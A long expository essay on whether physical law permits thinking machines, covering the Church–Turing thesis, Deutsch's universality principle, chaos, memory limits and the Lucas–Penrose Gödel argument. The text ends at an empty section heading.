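# Do the laws of physics allow machines to think?

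## The argument and what it claims

People think, and as far as anyone can tell they do it with their brains, which are physical objects. Many scientists and philosophers infer that physical law also permits a machine that thinks. This inference is the possibility argument. "Machine" here means any artefact that works by physical law, including a dish of cultured neurons as well as a digital computer. The argument matters most to people who hope or fear that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Those who accept the argument often conclude that only engineering problems remain.

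In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes described animals and the human body as machines but denied that any machine could reason. A machine might utter words, he wrote, but it could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it. He argued that a machine would need a separate organ for each particular action, and that no machine could hold enough organs for all the occasions of life. He concluded that the mind is immaterial. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie rejected the idea of an immaterial mind in *L'Homme machine* (1747). He pointed out that fever, opium and food all alter thought, and concluded that people are machines that think. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any calculation given the right instructions, which undercut Descartes's idea that a machine would need a separate part for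 every task. In 1950 Turing judged the question "Can machines think?" too vague to settle and proposed a game instead, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

### The steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

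1. People think.
2. Their brains do the thinking.
3. Brains obey physical law.
4. Whatever physical law lets one system do, it lets some artefact do.
5. Therefore physical law permits an artefact that thinks.

Hardly anyone disputes that people think. The dispute about brains and physical law is over what minds are. Physicalism holds that everything, including minds, either is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Interactionist dualism, which Descartes held, says that a non-physical mind exists and changes what the body does. If Descartes was right, a perfect copy of a brain might lack the non-physical mind that did the thinking. Property dualism, a milder view, holds that the world contains one kind of substance but has mental properties that the physical facts do not entail.

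A property dualist can accept the argument, at least where it concerns intelligent behaviour. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls himself a property dualist but still thinks human-level AI is possible, because he sees little evidence that anything non-mechanical steers the brain. He adds that the matter is not entirely settled while people know so little about brains and consciousness. The argument therefore does not require physicalism, only that physical law governs what brains do.

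The premise about artefacts holds because physical law makes no exception for things that people put together. If a certain arrangement of matter thinks, the same arrangement would behave the same way if a laboratory had assembled it. *The limits of the existence proof argument for general intelligence*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this on the grounds that a thing's existence does not prove that it could have come about in any other way, so human brains would not prove that anyone could grow a brain in a vat. This objection goes too far, because every pregnancy turns food into a brain by a route that physical law permits, and Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight to guide it. A laboratory that followed the natural route closely enough would get the same result.

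But that defence works because the artefact can be as similar to a brain as anyone likes. The less similar it is, the more argument the premise needs, and a silicon computer hardly resembles a brain.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a speech at the University of Toronto in 2025 in which he called the brain a biological computer and asked why a digital computer could not do the same things. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* reports that he offered this as a one-sentence summary of why AI will match human abilities. It is a natural thing to say, and it slides between conclusions of very different strength:

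- Some artefact could think.
- A digital computer could be as intelligent as a person.
- A digital computer could be conscious.

The four premises imply only the claim about artefacts. Extending it to digital computers requires knowing what they can do, and the standard account begins with the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Turing described in 1936. It has a finite set of internal states, a head that reads and writes, and a tape divided into squares that each hold one symbol. At every step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes there, which way it moves and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two rules. In state 1, the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2; in state 2, it writes 1, moves right and goes back to state 1. Started on a blank tape, it prints 0101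 and continues the pattern for ever, because there is no limit on the length of the tape or the number of steps.

Turing also showed that one such machine can simulate any of the others if its tape contains a description of that machine. A machine with this ability is called a universal computer. An ordinary laptop qualifies, except that its memory is finite. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* explains that a universal computer can perform any algorithmic process, given the right program and enough memory and time.

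The Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. *Could a machine think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) lists the thesis among the earliest reasons people had, by the 1950s, for believing that machines could think. But the thesis is about rules that a person could follow with pencil and paper. It does not imply that a brain recognising a face follows rules of that kind, or that a computer could reproduce what the brain does.

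So the claim that a digital computer could be as intelligent as a person needs a separate premise, that a computer can simulate whatever in the brain produces intelligent behaviour. To simulate a process is to represent its states as numbers and update them by rules that match how the process unfolds. Quanta Magazine (2015) gives the examples of adding on an abacus and flying an aeroplane. The premise would follow from the physical Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. This is a separate claim from the thesis about clerks. A weaker claim would also be enough, since the computer only has to simulate the workings of the brain that matter to intelligence.

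This conclusion also depends partly on a definition. Intelligence here means the capacity to solve problems, learn and act across many domains, judged by what a system can do. A simulation that reliably produces the behaviour of an intelligent person is therefore intelligent by definition.

Good behaviour does not, however, settle whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has experience and there is something it is like to be that system. Some properties survive simulation because they consist in a pattern of causes and effects, while others depend on the material. A simulated computer really is a computer, but a simulated rainstorm is not wet, as Chalmers notes. The claim that a digital computer could be conscious therefore needs the further premise that experience depends on the pattern and not on the material. Philosophers call this substrate independence, the view that a mental capacity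 depends on a system's organisation and not on what it is made of.

Functionalism is the best-known reason for believing that a machine could think. A functionalist defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Pain, for instance, is whatever state is typically caused by injury and leads to wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. If that is all pain is, then anything in such a state is in pain, whether it runs on neurons or transistors. Biological theorists of consciousness hold instead that consciousness requires living tissue. Chalmers agrees with functionalists about which systems are conscious, but as a property dualist he does not think consciousness is a functional role.

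Some people accept one of these conclusions without accepting the others. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, which rules out a thinking digital computer but not a thinking artefact of some other kind. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, the philosopher John Searle (1990) says that whether a machine can think is a completely different question from whether it could think just by running a program. He answers yes to the first, because he considers people machines, and no to the second.

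### Three published versions

The simplest version of the argument appears in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tells his interviewer, James Manyika, that the human brain is the only existence proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible. In mathematics, an existence proof shows that something exists, most directly by producing an example. The strength of this version is that it assumes little, since one can accept it without knowing how brains work or having any opinion about computers.

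For the same reason, the argument supports the possibility of a thinking artefact, but not specifically of thinking software. The LessWrong post points out that the existence of one thing does not prove that a fundamentally different thing is possible, and that software is very different from a brain. This objection is much stronger than the one it made about the vat. Hassabis also describes the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, which could connect brains to software, but this is an additional claim that the existence of brains does not establish.

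David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in an essay for *Aeon*, available in abridged form from the Oxford Martin School (2012), that AGI must be possible because of "the universality of computation". He means that, given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate, to any desired level of detail, everything that the laws of physics require physical objects to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program can emulate it. In a later talk, Deutsch (2018) says that he proved the universality of computation from quantum theory in 1985, with a quantum computer as the universal machine.

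Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about the essay, suggests that Deutsch could simply have pointed out that the brain thinks. That is true if the aim is a thinking artefact of any sort, but Deutsch wants a thinking program, and for this he needs universality or something like it. He also uses universality to answer Searle, who remarked that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems and now compare it to computers. Deutsch replies that universality is not a metaphor, because it follows from known physics.

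Deutsch claims that a simulation can be made as accurate as one likes, not that it can be perfect. The LessWrong post gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which nobody can simulate perfectly because the tiniest error in the starting position grows until the simulated pendulum no longer matches the real one. But the simulated pendulum still moves as double pendulums do. Similarly, a program does not have to predict Deutsch's next thought to have thoughts of the same quality.

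Getting from emulating a brain to thinking requires a further premise. In the 2012 essay, Deutsch mostly takes it for granted, and remarks that defining persons by their carbon content would be racist. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, a 2019 chapter, he states the premise explicitly, that all thinking is a form of computation. If so, a computer that emulates the computation does the thinking, just as a computer that simulates an abacus gets the real sum. He also argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology could remove. Searle could accept all the claims about universality and still reject the premise that thinking is computation.

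Chalmers's version, the emulation argument, has three premises that an opponent can dispute separately: the human brain is a machine, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long, and if they emulate it, there will be AI. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that there will be AI before long, unless a "defeater" such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents people from using the capacity. He defines emulation as simulating internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Whole brain emulation means doing this for one entire brain.

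He supports each premise separately. Every organ appears to consist of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. He argues that we could emulate the brain because computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely and biological knowledge is growing steadily. He stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour, so an emulated brain would count as AI almost by definition.

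Chalmers then sorts the well-known objections by what they deny. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denies that the brain is a machine. Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus deny that a computational machine could emulate it. Searle and Ned Block, another philosopher, deny that the emulation would have a mind, and Chalmers sets their objections aside for the moment with his stipulation about behaviour. He replies to Penrose that AI need not be a computer, because if brains use exotic quantum processes, engineers might build devices that use them too. This is a fair reply, but it no longer defends the claim about digital computers, only the weaker conclusion about artefacts.

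### Kinds of possibility

Chalmers argues about what people *will* be able to do, not about what physical law allows. The word "possible" can refer to either. It can also mean logically possible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as consistent with the laws of logic. Travel faster than light is logically possible but not physically possible, because a law of nature forbids it.

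Within the physically possible, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* distinguishes what is possible in theory from what technology can do. Proteins illustrate the difference. Hassabis puts the number of shapes that an average protein could fold into at roughly 10<sup>300</sup>. No law forbids a machine from checking them one after another, but the job would take longer than the age of the universe. It is physically possible and not practically feasible, since practical feasibility means that people could obtain the knowledge, time, energy and materials. (Hassabis's team predicted protein shapes anyway, with a program called AlphaFold that learned which few were plausible. One hopeless method does not make the goal hopeless.)

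Something can also be practically feasible before it is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the example of travelling from London to New York in less than an hour, which nobody can do because no one has built a plane that fast. But rockets already fly at the necessary speed, so the trip looks feasible for anyone prepared to pay for it.

The three published versions differ on this scale. The existence proof and Deutsch's argument are both about physical possibility, and Deutsch assumes enough time and memory. The memory needed could be enormous, since some functions that a Turing machine can compute would need more than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Chalmers claims practical feasibility, and so does Joao Fabiano in *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, where he summarises the reasoning as a step from the feasibility of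 whole brain emulation to the feasibility of human-level AI. Neither the existence of brains nor universality is enough to show practical feasibility.

People who say that "only engineering" remains usually mean that no law of nature forbids a thinking machine, but builders may also lack a theory. In 1850 anyone could see from the Sun that matter could give off that much light and heat. Nobody could have built a small sun, even with unlimited money and better furnaces, because nobody knew about nuclear fusion. Deutsch thinks AGI is in the same position. He holds that it must be possible, but that its would-be builders lack the necessary philosophy. A missing theory does not always stop a builder, however. Evolution produced brains without one, and Chalmers lists artificial evolution and machine learning among the ways people might produce AI without first writing out how it works.

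## Does physics guarantee that a computer could simulate a brain?

The possibility argument extends from brains to digital computers only if a computer can simulate whatever in the brain produces intelligent behaviour. People often cite the Church–Turing thesis to show that it can, but the thesis is only about calculation by rule.

### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosophers Copeland and Shagrir (2019) point out that Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church were both trying to capture what an idealised worker of this kind could calculate by rote. Turing's main argument assumes that the worker can take in only so many symbols at a glance, changes at most one of them in a simple operation, and has a finite number of states of mind. Given those limits, a Turing machine can reproduce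 every step the worker takes. But these are limits on a person calculating. In a brain, ions cross the membranes of billions of neurons at once and voltages vary continuously, and Turing's argument gives no reason to think that a Turing machine could reproduce those processes.

Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, takes the term "Church–Turing fallacy" from Copeland. The fallacy is to reason that because the brain is a mechanism and a Turing machine can carry out anything mechanical, a Turing machine can do what the brain does. This reasoning uses "mechanical" in two senses. The Church–Turing thesis applies the word to instructions that a clerk can follow without insight, whereas a brain is mechanical only in the sense that it works by physical causes.

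One of Piccinini's examples comes from the Churchlands, who wrote in 1990 that a standard computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. He calls this radically false, because of results that go back to Turing. The best known concerns the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. The rule for a correct answer is clear, yet no program gives the correct answer in every case. Suppose somebody had written a checker that did. They could then write a second program that uses the checker to find out whether it will itself stop. This program would loop for ever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "loops", so the checker would be wrong about it either way.

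Turing did not commit the fallacy. In 1948 he called rule-following "discipline" and wrote that intelligence also requires "initiative." He thought the task was to discover what initiative is in people and then try to copy it in machines.

Piccinini also distinguishes the claim that a computer can simulate the brain from the claim that the brain is itself a computer. Stomachs do not compute, even if a program can model digestion. If a computer can simulate every physical system, it can simulate brains, but this would not reveal anything special about brains. That does not weaken the possibility argument, which only requires that brains can be simulated.

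### Deutsch's principle

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed as a physical principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite system that could really exist. The computer must work "by finite means", which means that at each step only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change has a finite description.

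By his definition, a computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes the two indistinguishable to an outside experimenter. If the experimenter prepares both in corresponding ways and measures corresponding quantities, each possible result has the same probability for both. The computer's internal workings can differ from the system's in any way.

In classical physics, a Turing machine fails this test. The position of a classical particle can take any value in a continuous range, and there are more such values than finite strings of symbols, so finite inputs cannot represent most states exactly. A Turing machine can approximate them as closely as anyone wants, but Deutsch required a perfect simulation.

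He got it by changing both the physics and the computer. The memory of his universal quantum computer is made of two-state units, now known as qubits, each of which can be in state 0, in state 1 or in a combination of the two with continuously variable weights. Its possible programs therefore also form a continuum. Even so, it cannot perfectly simulate a completely isolated quantum system, because sequences of its few basic operations can approximate any desired change of state as closely as one likes but cannot always produce it exactly.

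To close this last gap, Deutsch used the third law of thermodynamics, by which no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. He inferred that no real system is completely isolated from its surroundings, so its behaviour is always slightly noisy. The next step can be pictured using a disc covered in dots so dense that every point has a dot arbitrarily close to it. Most points on the rim have no dot on them, and no average of dots will produce them. But every point inside the rim lies within some triangle of dots, so a weighted average of the three corners gives that point exactly. Isolated systems are like points on the rim, and real, noisy systems are like points inside. The dots are what the quantum computer can do exactly. Because it can also generate random numbers with any probabilities, it can mix them in the right proportions and so perfectly simulate any noisy system whose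 state space has a finite number of dimensions.

This theorem proves less than Deutsch recalled in 2018, when he said he had proved the universality of computation from quantum theory. In the 1985 paper he concludes only that quantum theory is compatible with his principle. He writes that whether nature obeys it must remain open until people better understand the state space and dynamics of the universe. He found some encouragement in the physics of black holes, which seems to allow only a finite number of distinguishable states inside any closed surface. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, big enough to hold a brain, his formula gives about e to the power of 10<sup>68</sup> states.

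Deutsch considers the principle empirical and compares it to the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because there are infinitely many programs and nobody could check that all of them fail to simulate a given system. But if a well-tested theory contradicted it, physicists would have to give it up. Logic doesn't guarantee the principle either. Deutsch sees nothing paradoxical in a physical device that solves the halting problem, and he describes testing one by running programs on an ordinary computer to see whether any of them stops after the device has classified it as running forever.

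As of 2015, nobody had derived the principle from known physics, even in a version that requires only approximation to any chosen accuracy, according to a column by the computer scientist Michael Nielsen that Scientific American reprinted. One obstacle is that physicists do not know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. Nielsen was more hopeful about the Standard Model, the theory of every known particle and force except gravity. The physicist John Preskill and his collaborators had shown how quantum computers could efficiently simulate simpler theories of the same type, and Nielsen thought a proof for the Standard Model might arrive within a few years.

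The general principle that a computer could simulate every physical system is still unproved, so physics does not guarantee it. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) reviews several versions of the principle and reports that nobody knows which of them is correct, if any. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) calls it a conjecture and argues that nobody could obtain the equations for a brain anyway. A brain is a much easier case than the universe, though, because it contains no black holes and the unsolved problems of quantum gravity have no obvious bearing on it.

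### Three theses and the challenges to them

Under the name "physical Church–Turing thesis", different writers defend claims of very different strength. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, sort them into three:

- **Modest:** a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes.
- **Bold:** a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.
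- **Super-bold:** a Turing machine can settle every question about how any physical system behaves, including questions about its whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable.

The super-bold thesis implies the bold thesis, which in turn implies the modest one. The possibility argument requires only that the bold thesis hold for brains. The modest thesis would support the argument only if there were independent evidence that brains compute.

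The most exotic challenge is a machine that uses relativity to solve the halting problem. In a version by the mathematician István Németi and his colleagues, an ordinary computer stays on Earth while an observer flies into a huge, slowly rotating black hole. As the observer approaches, the clock on Earth runs faster and faster relative to the observer's, without limit, so the computer's endless future fits into a finite time for the observer. The computer runs the program in question and signals the observer if the program halts. If no signal has arrived by the end of that finite time, the observer knows that the program never halts. If such a machine could exist, and if what it does counts as computing, all three theses would be false.

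It probably could not exist. The physicist-philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected in 1993 that the signal might destroy whoever received it, and others that an endless computation needs endless memory. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, add a more general obstacle. In ordinary flat space, observers can gain time on a computer by accelerating, just as the travelling twin in Einstein's famous puzzle ages less than the twin at home. But quantum theory predicts that accelerating observers find empty space warm, and the harder they accelerate, the hotter it gets. If α is the factor by which the computer speeds up, T the highest temperature the observer can survive and τ the time on the observer's own clock, then in natural units

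ln α ≤ πTτ.

The limit on the speed-up grows exponentially with τ, so the speed-up can be enormous, but it is always finite, and solving the halting problem this way requires an infinite one. Borsten and Kim find similar limits in many other realistic spacetimes and conclude that quantum effects rule these machines out, at least for observers with bodies.

True randomness is a less exotic problem. Church showed in 1940 that no Turing machine can compute an infinite, genuinely random sequence of digits, so the bold thesis is false as stated if some physical system can produce such digits without limit. The problem is minor because the thesis can be changed to give the computer a source of random numbers. Deutsch notes that a Turing machine with such a source could simulate, as closely as desired, any finite random process that proceeds in discrete steps.

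Continuous quantities are less of a problem for simulation than they seem, because approximate values are usually enough. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so almost every point on a continuous scale is a number that no program can print out digit by digit. Piccinini has argued from this that the bold thesis fails if physical quantities are continuous. Copeland and Shagrir reply that this refutes only a version that demands exact values. To add two lengths to within a thousandth of a millimetre, for example, a program needs each length only to within half of that, even if no program could print all of their digits. Under most known physical laws, sufficiently precise inputs likewise give an answer as precise as needed. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an exception, showing that the ordinary wave equation can turn a computable starting condition into an outcome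 that no program can compute. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky answered that the starting condition is so complicated that it would hardly arise in nature, and that physics never gets beyond a few decimal places anyway.

Some questions about physical systems are undecidable, which means that no program answers them correctly in every case. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved this about whether a material has a spectral gap, a definite jump in energy between its lowest state and the next one up. They showed that any general method for deciding whether a model material has a gap would also solve the halting problem, though they acknowledge that their model is highly artificial. Results like this count against the super-bold thesis but not the bold one, because a computer can simulate a system step by step even if it can't answer every question about where the system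 will end up. For example, a universal computer is trivial to simulate, but whether it will ever halt is undecidable.

### Is the universe algorithmic?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) reach a much stronger conclusion in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, which attracted wide attention that year. They argue that no algorithm could generate the whole of physical reality, so the universe cannot be a computer simulation. If they are right, the bold thesis is hard to defend.

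Faizal and colleagues treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a finite list of axioms with rules for deriving consequences. Such a theory would have to be consistent and include arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements in its language would then be unprovable from its axioms. They suggest that these unprovable truths correspond to real physical facts, for instance about the detailed states of black holes. They conclude that a complete account of nature needs something non-algorithmic, which they model as an external "truth predicate" that certifies truths the axioms cannot prove. A simulation is algorithmic, so it would leave out this part of reality.

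Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that the argument from undecidability against simulation rests on a confusion between proving things about a process and running it. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours. Some questions about the grid are undecidable, including whether a given pattern will ever settle down. Yet any laptop can run the game, because working out the next state only requires applying the rules to the current one. Undecidability would block a simulation only if getting from one moment to the next in nature required solving an undecidable problem, and nobody has evidence that it does.

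Redden is right about this, so the argument fails as far as simulation goes. A program might reproduce everything black holes do even if no theory can prove every truth about them. In a friendlier letter, *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026) asked for a clarification that the claim is not about human minds. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) agreed in their *Reply* that they mean nature itself, independent of any observer, but they did not address the difference between proving truths and running a program. They also take no position on whether human brains do anything non-algorithmic, so even if they were right about the universe, it would not follow that a computer could not simulate a brain.

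### A warm, noisy brain

Copeland and Shagrir wrote in 2019 that there is "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold thesis is false in the actual universe, though they think it premature to call it true. The thesis is more likely to hold for brains than for the universe as a whole. Piccinini, who is skeptical of quick arguments from computability to the mind, notes that brains are fairly small systems in small regions of space, with no apparent access to the exotic spacetimes that relativistic machines would need.

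Heat removes much of the remaining worry. In 1990, the physicist Cristopher Moore described a universal computer consisting of a single particle bouncing between mirrors inside a square. The particle's exact position encodes the contents of the computer's memory, and any error in that position doubles every round. Predicting where the particle will be after *k* rounds, even to within half the width of the square, requires knowing its starting position to within 2<sup>−(*k*+1)</sup> of that width. For 100 rounds in a square one metre wide, that is about 4 × 10<sup>−31</sup> metres, more than a thousand trillion times smaller than an atomic nucleus, so the slightest thermal jitter in the mirrors would wreck the computation.

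Random molecular motion would disrupt any uncomputable process in the brain that relied on very fine detail. Neurons sit in warm salt water, where molecules constantly jostle them. If a thought depended on the fortieth decimal place of a voltage, the jostling would scramble that digit before the brain could use it, and nobody could reliably solve the same problem twice. This noise makes a brain easier to simulate in one respect, because the simulation can ignore any detail the noise would drown out. Only the statistics of the noise itself matter, and a computer can imitate those.

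None of this rules out uncomputable processes in the brain. If Penrose is right about quantum processes there, the bold thesis is false of brains. Noise does not refute him, because his proposal relies on a new kind of physics, not on extra decimal places. But he needs positive evidence for those processes, and general facts about undecidability, randomness or continuous quantities are not evidence for them.

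### Chaos

A more familiar objection, which doesn't depend on exotic physics, is that brains may be chaotic, like the double pendulum. If so, a simulation would soon diverge from the brain it was copying. Piccinini notes that chaos can arise in any system with more than two variables that interact in a complicated enough way, and brains have vastly more than two.

Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a simulated brain grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every half second. An error that starts at size δ reaches size δe<sup>2*t*</sup> after *t* seconds. If the simulation starts out accurate to one part in a billion, the error is as large as the signal when e<sup>2*t*</sup> reaches a billion, which takes ½ ln(10<sup>9</sup>), or about 10.4 seconds. Making the starting data a million times more accurate adds only about seven seconds. Following the brain for an hour would require knowing the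 starting state to more than 3,100 decimal places, which is far more precise than any physical measurement.

Strictly speaking, chaos does not refute the bold thesis. The number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the time, so any finite period needs only finitely many, and a universal computer could handle them if somebody supplied them. But if simulating a brain means predicting what one particular person will be thinking a minute from now, chaos on this scale makes it hopeless, because nobody can supply that many digits.

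The possibility argument does not require predicting a brain's exact trajectory. Imagine two perfect copies of a brain in identical rooms. Thermal noise would make them differ slightly within an instant, and those differences would soon grow until the copies were having different thoughts, but both could still think. If intelligence required following one exact trajectory, the two copies could not both be intelligent. Similarly, someone who adds 17 and 25 on Monday and again on Tuesday gets 42 both times, even though their neurons fire in a different pattern each time.

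A brain could follow many different trajectories and still be able to do arithmetic or hold a conversation. To reproduce these abilities, a simulation has to stay within that range of trajectories, but it doesn't have to match any particular one.

This answer, however, applies only to errors in the brain's momentary state, which real brains suffer all the time, and not to errors in the rules. If the model's synapses are slightly too excitable, the simulation may drift out of the range and into something like a seizure. As Piccinini says, whether an approximation is adequate depends on what it is for. If the aim is to reproduce intelligence, the simulated brain has to keep solving problems and making sense. Chaos does not settle in advance whether it will, and someone has to build it to find out.

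### Enough time and memory

Claims of universality usually include the condition "given enough time and memory". This condition is easy to overlook, but no computer could meet it for an exact simulation of a brain.

An exact description of a two-state quantum system, one of the simplest objects in physics, requires an ordinary computer to store a number for each of the system's two basic states. Two such systems together have four basic states (00, 01, 10 and 11), and each further system doubles the count, so *L* systems have 2<sup>*L*</sup>. Because the systems can be in a combination of all these states at once, an exact description needs about 2<sup>*L*</sup> numbers. For 300 systems, that is roughly 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even a computer that stored a billion numbers in every one of them would run out of room.

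Landgrebe and Smith estimate that a human brain contains roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles. Even if each had only two states, describing them would take 2 to the power of 10<sup>26</sup> numbers, a figure about 30 trillion trillion digits long. A program can save memory by recalculating numbers when it needs them instead of storing them, but it then takes longer to run. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the general rule that a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, but the time it needs grows exponentially.

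So Deutsch's argument does not quite guarantee that a computer could simulate a brain, because his universal computer is an idealised model with unlimited memory. If the universe cannot hold the memory needed to simulate a brain particle by particle, then such a simulation is physically impossible on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer would need far less memory, because 300 qubits can hold the state of 300 two-state systems. This advantage is one reason many computer scientists doubt that ordinary computers can efficiently simulate everything in nature, even if they can simulate it all eventually.

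Defenders of the possibility argument can therefore reply in two ways. They can say that the thinking computer might have to be a quantum computer, which keeps the appeal to universality but gives up the claim that the computers people actually use would be enough. Or they can say that an ordinary computer does not need to track every particle, because intelligence depends on coarser features of the brain, such as which neurons fire and how strongly they affect one another. The second reply is much more promising. Neuroscientists already model neurons with ordinary equations for voltages and currents, and the memory such a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons and connections, not exponentially. But no theorem about universal computers can establish that such a model includes everything intelligence requires, because that depends on how brains work.

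## Gödel's theorem and the claim that brains do something uncomputable

Lucas and Penrose think mathematical logic provides positive evidence that brains do something no computer could copy. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for basic arithmetic fails to prove some arithmetical truths. Lucas and Penrose argue that human mathematicians can see the truths such rules miss. If so, no program can do everything mathematicians do, and the bold thesis is false of their brains.

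### The two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated so exactly that a program can check whether a proof follows them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for proof by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A machine can print the theorems of any formal system one after another, so a limit on formal systems is also a limit on theorem-proving machines.

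Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then built, for a given system S, a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because S can check proofs. That contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore does not prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true. This is the first incompleteness theorem. IAI's *Gödel and the nature of the mind* explains that adding G to the axioms does not help, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence.

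The second theorem is that no consistent system of this strength can prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency. For S, this sentence is written Con(S), and it states that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. The reasoning in the previous paragraph is simple enough to carry out in S, so S can prove "if Con(S), then G". If S could also prove Con(S), it could prove G, which a consistent S cannot do. A stronger system can prove Con(S). For example, second-order arithmetic proves the consistency sentence of Peano arithmetic, third-order arithmetic proves that of second-order arithmetic, and so on.

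### Lucas's argument

In 1961, Lucas argued against any claim that the human mind is a particular machine. He reasoned that such a machine has a definite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the arithmetic it produces matches the theorems of some formal system S. The machine will never produce G, the Gödel sentence of S, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that the mind is not that machine.

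The obvious repair is to give the machine G as an extra axiom. Lucas answers that this makes it a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. A machine that could add infinitely many Gödel sentences would still have one that its procedure never reached. Lucas claims to have a method for refuting each proposed machine as it comes along, not a once-and-for-all proof that minds are better than machines.

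Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He agreed that any particular machine has limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of them. He wrote that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have no right to be very pleased when a machine does. Outwitting one machine also doesn't mean outwitting them all, since another might be cleverer. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with a sentence equivalent to "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but nobody would conclude that they have a mental power Lucas lacks.

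### The disputed step

Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and S can prove this itself. To assert G outright, a person has to know that S is consistent. Hardly any mathematician doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas's argument requires people to know the same of a system that describes all of their own mathematical reasoning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected, in conversation with Lucas before the paper came out, that people may be unable to establish their own consistency. If people are formal systems, this inability follows from the second theorem.

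Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the system might be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that he could get help from other mathematicians and from computers. But writing out the sentence, even with help, would not establish whether the system was consistent.

Lucas has a better reply about consistency. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent machine would be ready to assert anything. People contradict themselves too, but they treat their contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them when they notice. This is a fair description of people, but it would also fit a machine with a contradiction that never came up, or one whose logic kept a contradiction from implying everything. Mathematicians can also take a long time to notice their mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for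 any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. The computer scientist Drew McDermott uses this case to argue that real mathematicians look nothing like a system that prints only certified truths.

Lucas also suggests that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all. Perhaps they do, but the assumption could still be false.

Another objection is that a person says only a finite amount in a lifetime, so a program could in principle contain all of it. Lucas answers that the question is what a person *could* do, whether or not they ever do it. This reply is reasonable if the subject is minds in the abstract, but AGI only has to do the intellectual work that people actually do, which does not include working out their own Gödel sentences.

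### Gödel's disjunction

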